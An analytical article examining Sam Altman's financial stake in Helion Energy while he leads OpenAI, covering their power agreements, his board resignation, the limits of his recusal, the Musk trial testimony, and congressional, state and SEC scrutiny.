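The companies reached an agreement around that time. According to Business Today's summary of the Journal's report, OpenAI obtained the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts from Helion by 2035. In May Altman testified that he knew of a second agreement, from March 2026, but was not familiar with its details. The two accounts almost certainly describe the same deal.

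Yet in the same month, a Helion spokesperson still referred to a "potential deal" with OpenAI in a statement to GeekWire. The simplest explanation is that the March agreement is another option, which allows OpenAI to buy but leaves the purchase uncertain until there is a site, a price and a working plant. That would also explain how OpenAI could agree to such a large number while its own staff doubted the technology, since it risks very little if it owes nothing until Helion delivers.

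Neither company has published the contract, so it is unclear whether OpenAI paid for the right, how the companies would price the power, and whether the final terms include the 12.5 per cent share discussed in the talks.

Business Today reports that Helion cited the agreement to prospective investors while raising money. OpenAI had refused to buy shares at Altman's price, but its name still helped Helion sell shares to others. An investor who heard "50 gigawatts" would have needed to ask how much of that OpenAI was obliged to buy.

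### Altman leaves the board

Altman announced on 23 March 2026, the day of the Axios story, that he had stepped down from Helion's board. He wrote on X that Helion and OpenAI were starting to explore working together "at significant scale" and that this made it untenable for him to serve on both boards. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership* (Lamba, 2026) reported that Altman would keep a financial interest in Helion and recuse himself from any negotiations between the companies.

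Kirtley gave the same reason in an email to GeekWire, saying the decision "enables Helion and OpenAI to partner on future opportunities". He again praised Altman's push for speed and said he looked forward to working with him "in this new capacity", but did not specify what that was. Altman's only announced role at Helion after that day was as a shareholder.

Altman gave up the chairmanship and his seat on Helion's board, and with them a director's vote and regular access to the company's confidential plans. His exit also ended a legal difficulty. Directors have a duty to act in their company's interest, and as a director of both companies, Altman owed loyalty to both the buyer and the seller in a power contract, whose interests conflict on price. Since March he has owed that duty only to OpenAI.

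Altman kept his shares, about a third of Helion, so he has as strong a financial reason to want a deal that favours the company as he had when he was chairman. He may also have kept most of his influence, depending on the voting rights his shares carry and how much Kirtley still seeks his advice.

The timing also weakens the stated reason. Altman said the companies were beginning to explore a partnership, but Axios reported the same day that their talks were already advanced, and they reached an agreement that month. Altman was almost certainly still Helion's chairman during most of the negotiations. The Next Web credited OpenAI with handling the conflict more formally than before because he left ahead of the talks, but the talks had already begun when he left, although the agreement was not yet public.

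A year earlier, in April 2025, Altman had also stepped down as chairman of Oklo, a company developing small nuclear fission reactors. According to The Next Web, he did so to "avoid conflict of interest" and to allow OpenAI to pursue energy deals with Oklo.

Altman left Oklo in April 2025 over the prospect of a deal with OpenAI, which makes his long stay at Helion harder to explain. OpenAI already had an agreement with Helion by then, and he remained chairman there for another 11 months. Oklo was not selling electricity from a reactor in April 2025 either, which weakens the possible defence that the Helion conflict had little practical effect because the 2024 agreement was only an option on power that did not exist.

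## Whether recusal answered the conflict of interest

A conflict of interest exists when someone who makes decisions for an organisation also has a personal interest that could sway them, even if they do nothing wrong. Altman could sincerely believe that Helion was the best supplier for OpenAI and still be badly placed to judge, because he would profit if OpenAI chose it.

There are four common remedies, and each removes a different part of the problem.

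| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves | What Altman did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Secrecy, so colleagues can treat the person's advice with caution | The interest, the influence and the vote | OpenAI's board knew of his interest in Helion by 2023, according to Zilis |
| Recusal | The vote | The interest, and any influence before the vote | He abstained by 2023, according to Zilis, and says he has done so consistently |
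| Resignation from one post | The duty to one of the two companies, and formal power there | The interest, and power at the other company | He left Helion's board on 23 March 2026 |
| Sale of the shares | The financial interest | Friendships and reputation | He kept his stake of about a third |

Only selling his stake would have removed Altman's financial reason to favour Helion. A sale might have hurt Helion as well as him, since other investors would likely have worried if the chairman sold a third of a fusion company before its machine worked. OpenAI could also have avoided the problem by refusing to deal with Helion. It would have lost no electricity so far, but it would have ruled out a possible supplier because of who owned it.

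### What Altman said under oath

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission and enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. OpenAI replied that Musk had supported a for-profit arm, had wanted to control it, and was now trying to hurt a competitor of his own AI company.

Altman testified on 12 May 2026 that he had consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked what that meant in practice, Altman said the recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", GeekWire reported.

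Those steps come late in a deal, after somebody has suggested it and staff have assessed it. Altman's answer does not rule out his taking part in either of those earlier stages, and he did suggest one deal himself, the $500 million investment that OpenAI turned down.

Altman had described his recusal more broadly in March, when he left Helion's board and wrote that he would "still be recused from negotiations" (Outlook Business, *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board*). The word "still" implies that he was already staying out of them. That may well be true, because he testified that he did not know the details of the March 2026 agreement, which a negotiator would have known. His testimony may also have left things out, since it was a short answer to a hostile lawyer. But neither description rules out that he proposed a deal.

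Altman also acknowledged that he spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, and that he did this work while chairing Helion. This makes it difficult to fully separate the two roles. A chief executive who decides that his company should secure tens of gigawatts for the 2030s improves the prospects of any company that offers to supply them, even if he never names that supplier.

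Molo also asked about a $200 million data deal between OpenAI and Reddit, in which Altman had a large personal stake. Altman, who had taken part in the negotiations, said the deal came out of mediation under the threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to join because he knew the most about it. His explanation is reasonable, but it also shows a practical weakness of recusal, which is that the person with the conflict often knows the subject best. As Helion's chairman, Altman probably knew the company better than anyone else at OpenAI.

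The jury never reached these questions. On 18 May it took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with its finding and dismissed the case. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff promised an appeal.

Wieder reported in *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* that Musk's complaint accused Altman of self-dealing (using a position of trust to make deals that benefit oneself) and named Helion as an example. The dismissal did not decide that accusation, so it does not prove that Altman handled Helion properly.

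### The case against relying on recusal

Musk's lawyers, a congressional committee and a group of state attorneys general have each made parts of one argument. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Altman stood to gain if Helion did well.
2. As OpenAI's chief executive, he could propose deals with Helion and influence the staff who assessed them.
3. Recusal took away his vote but left that influence in place.
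4. Recusal therefore did not remove the conflict.

Nobody seriously disputes that Altman stood to gain. Financial disclosures in the Musk case put his holdings in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion, including $1.65 billion in Helion. Musk's lawyers also pointed to the payments company Stripe and the chip start-up Cerebras, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Helion matters far more to his finances than either. At the $35 billion valuation he proposed, his Helion stake would have been worth roughly $10 billion.

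That figure overstates what Altman would have gained at OpenAI's expense. If the June 2026 valuation of $15.5 billion was about right, OpenAI would have paid $500 million for shares worth about $220 million. The $280 million overpayment would have benefited Helion's existing shareholders in proportion to their holdings. Altman's part would have been a little over $80 million, which is more than enough to create a conflict. The rest of the rise to $10 billion would have been a gain on paper.

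A start-up's valuation depends on what investors expect, so the March agreement with OpenAI probably helped Helion raise money at a higher price, although Helion's new results from Polaris may have helped as well. Altman's defenders can reply that OpenAI has bought no power from Helion, but Helion could benefit from the agreement without selling any.

The claim about influence is also well supported. Altman proposed an investment, and some employees were wary of discussing it in writing. Their wariness suggests that they thought the proposal looked bad, but it does not show that he pressured them.

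One reply is that the board knew about his interest. Directors who know that a proposal comes from a part-owner of the seller can ask harder questions and seek advice elsewhere. Disclosure helps less with employees, who may know about the chief executive's shares and still hesitate to tell him that his fusion company will not work.

The critics are worried about Altman's power at OpenAI, where he is still chief executive and a director. Another reply to them is that he has left Helion's board, but that did not make OpenAI's staff more independent of him.

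### Proposing a deal and then not voting on it

The dispute is about how much recusal achieves when the person still has influence. For example, a hospital director who owns a third of a company that makes scanners might suggest that the hospital buy one and ask her staff to look into it, then leave the room when the trustees vote.

Her absence helps somewhat, because the purchase cannot go through on her vote and the trustees can speak more freely without her. But she shaped the choice they are voting on by picking the manufacturer and deciding to buy now. The staff who wrote the assessment depend on her for pay and promotion, and other manufacturers may never have had a chance to make an offer. If the trustees are busy and the report is favourable, they will probably approve the purchase.

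If a hospital director had a stake in a scanner manufacturer, a stricter recusal would begin with someone else deciding whether the hospital needed a scanner. Several manufacturers would then compete, and the staff would report directly to the trustees on this purchase. The director could still answer technical questions in writing. By Altman's own description, his recusal was narrower than this.

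The best evidence in Altman's favor is that OpenAI rejected the $500 million proposal, which closely resembles the hospital case. Altman, its chief executive, had suggested the deal, so the rejection shows that his influence had limits.

One refusal is still limited evidence that the safeguards work, because the price was so high that the deal was easy to reject. A moderately bad deal would be a better test. The power agreements of 2024 and March 2026 might provide such a test, but their terms are secret.

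OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that Altman had "consistently followed policies and been transparent about his investments", as Quartz reported. In court in 2026, Taylor again called Altman "transparent" and stressed that Altman had recused himself from the Helion discussions, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*.

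Taylor is in a good position to know whether Altman followed OpenAI's policy, and there is no evidence that he is wrong. But OpenAI has not published the policy, so outsiders can't tell from his assurance whether following it would resolve the critics' objection. If the policy lets an executive propose a deal with his own company as long as he does not vote on it, Altman could follow it and the objection would still stand.

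Mark Molumphy, a corporate governance lawyer in the San Francisco Bay Area, told Latitude Media that self-dealing is "very hard to avoid" when someone has interests in companies that do business with each other, and he called this a very big problem in Silicon Valley. Technology executives do often invest in start-ups that later want to sell to their employers, though few own a third of the supplier, as Altman does.

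### Why his lack of OpenAI shares cuts both ways

Altman has repeatedly said he owns no direct stake in OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported that he confirmed in court an indirect interest through Y Combinator. Quartz put his salary at about $65,000 in 2024.

Altman could have asked for a large block of OpenAI shares, which would now be worth far more than his Helion stake. His decision to go without them makes it harder to argue that money is his main motive.

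Critics can draw the opposite conclusion. A chief executive who owns a lot of his company's stock loses money when it makes a bad deal, but Altman has very little to lose in that way. His outside investments are also the main way he can profit from OpenAI's growth.

The critics are right about the incentive, but giving Altman OpenAI shares would not easily have fixed it. If OpenAI overpaid for Helion shares, he would gain in proportion to his stake in Helion and lose in proportion to his stake in OpenAI. The two would cancel out only if he owned about 30 per cent of both companies. In the example above, he would have lost $14 million on the overpayment through a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI and gained more than $80 million through his stake in Helion. OpenAI shares would have mattered more if the company had relied on Helion for all its power, because Helion's failure could then have cost him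 billions.

### Oversight inside OpenAI

Complaints about Altman's disclosures predate the dispute over Helion's price. OpenAI's board removed him in November 2023 and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors worried about how little they knew of his personal investments and felt they could not tell how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the House Oversight Committee later quoted. Helen Toner, one of those directors, said in 2024 that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, although he presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company.

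These complaints are compatible with the claim that the board knew about Helion. Altman's investment in Helion was public from 2021, and he chaired the company openly. The directors could have known all about it but very little about the hundreds of other companies in his portfolio. The 2023 complaints are therefore weak evidence that he hid his interest in Helion, and better evidence that OpenAI relied on him to volunteer information about his investments and had no reliable way to check it.

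Altman returned five days after his removal, after most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and a new board under Taylor took over. A law firm investigated and concluded in March 2024 that his conduct did not require his removal. The new board assigned an audit committee to review potential conflicts involving directors and officers. Taylor described the committee as fully independent.

Such a committee could supply much of what a narrow recusal lacks by examining a deal before the board votes and hearing from staff in private. OpenAI has not published the committee's rules or findings, and nobody has said publicly whether it reviewed the 2024 Helion agreement, the $500 million proposal or the March 2026 agreement.

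When a chief executive steps aside, the decision would normally pass to the next most senior person, who at OpenAI is Brockman, the president. Besides his stake in Helion, Brockman has a percentage of Altman's family fund and shares in two start-ups that Altman backed, all of which came out during the Musk trial. Because his financial ties to Altman extend well beyond Helion, he is poorly placed to oversee any deal in which Altman has an interest, and the job has to fall to directors who have no such ties.

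### Congress and the states

James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman on 8 May 2026. He said the committee was investigating whether executives use money from nonprofits to inflate the value of other companies in which they have an interest. He set a deadline of 22 May for a briefing from the OpenAI officer who oversees the audit committee, and for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies and documents going back to 2015. He did not ask Altman to testify, although The Decoder reported that he had demanded it.

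Comer's theory only partly fits Helion. OpenAI declined to invest, so its money did not directly raise Helion's valuation. OpenAI has also raised far more from investors than from donors. Musk, an important early donor, gave about $38 million, while Microsoft invested $13 billion, so a $500 million investment in Helion would have been mostly investors' money. Comer's request for the policies is more useful, because they would show whether Altman was allowed to propose the deal. There is no public sign that OpenAI has handed them over or that the committee has reached any conclusion.

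Ten Republican state attorneys general, led by Austin Knudsen of Montana, wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on the day Altman testified. They accused him of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. They wanted the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings with special care if the company sold shares to the public.

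The attorneys general were mainly concerned about state pension funds. Many of these invest through index funds, which buy the shares of every company in a stock market index. In a letter described in Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026), the attorneys general wrote that the pension funds would be "forced buyers" if OpenAI joined the big indexes. Their index funds would have to buy OpenAI's shares even if the pension funds distrusted Altman.

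The accusation of a "history of self-dealing" goes further than the public evidence on Helion, which shows one rejected proposal and two agreements with unknown terms. The request for disclosure is easier to defend, because it would be reasonable even if Altman had done nothing wrong. The SEC has not publicly responded.

### What a public offering would reveal

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed preliminary paperwork with the SEC for an initial public offering. The company said it was announcing the filing because it expected the news to leak, according to Associated Press' *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026). A confidential filing lets the regulator comment on drafts before investors see them. The company must publish the document at least 15 days before it begins marketing the shares.

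Chang (2026) noted in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* that the filing prepares the way for closer scrutiny of OpenAI's deals with companies connected to its leaders. The SEC's long-standing rules require a company to describe any transaction of more than $120,000 in which a director or executive has a material interest. In a first offering, this covers roughly the last three financial years. The company must also explain how it reviews and approves such transactions, which would make at least an outline of OpenAI's policy public.

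That will not happen soon. In September, Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because concerns about AI safety made this "an ill-advised moment" (Ma 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). In November, Brockman said he expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). OpenAI is meanwhile trying to raise about $30 billion privately, partly in case the offering is delayed further.

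If OpenAI goes public in 2027, both of its known agreements with Helion should fall within the three years. OpenAI might argue that an option for which it paid nothing has no amount to report. That argument would be risky because the option lets OpenAI buy up to 50 gigawatts, Altman owns about a third of Helion, and ten attorneys general have asked the SEC to look for this kind of omission.

The rules cover transactions that a company has made or is still considering, so OpenAI may never have to describe the $500 million proposal, which it rejected. Investors could learn the terms of the power agreements and still not find out how Altman's proposal reached OpenAI's staff, or who turned it down.
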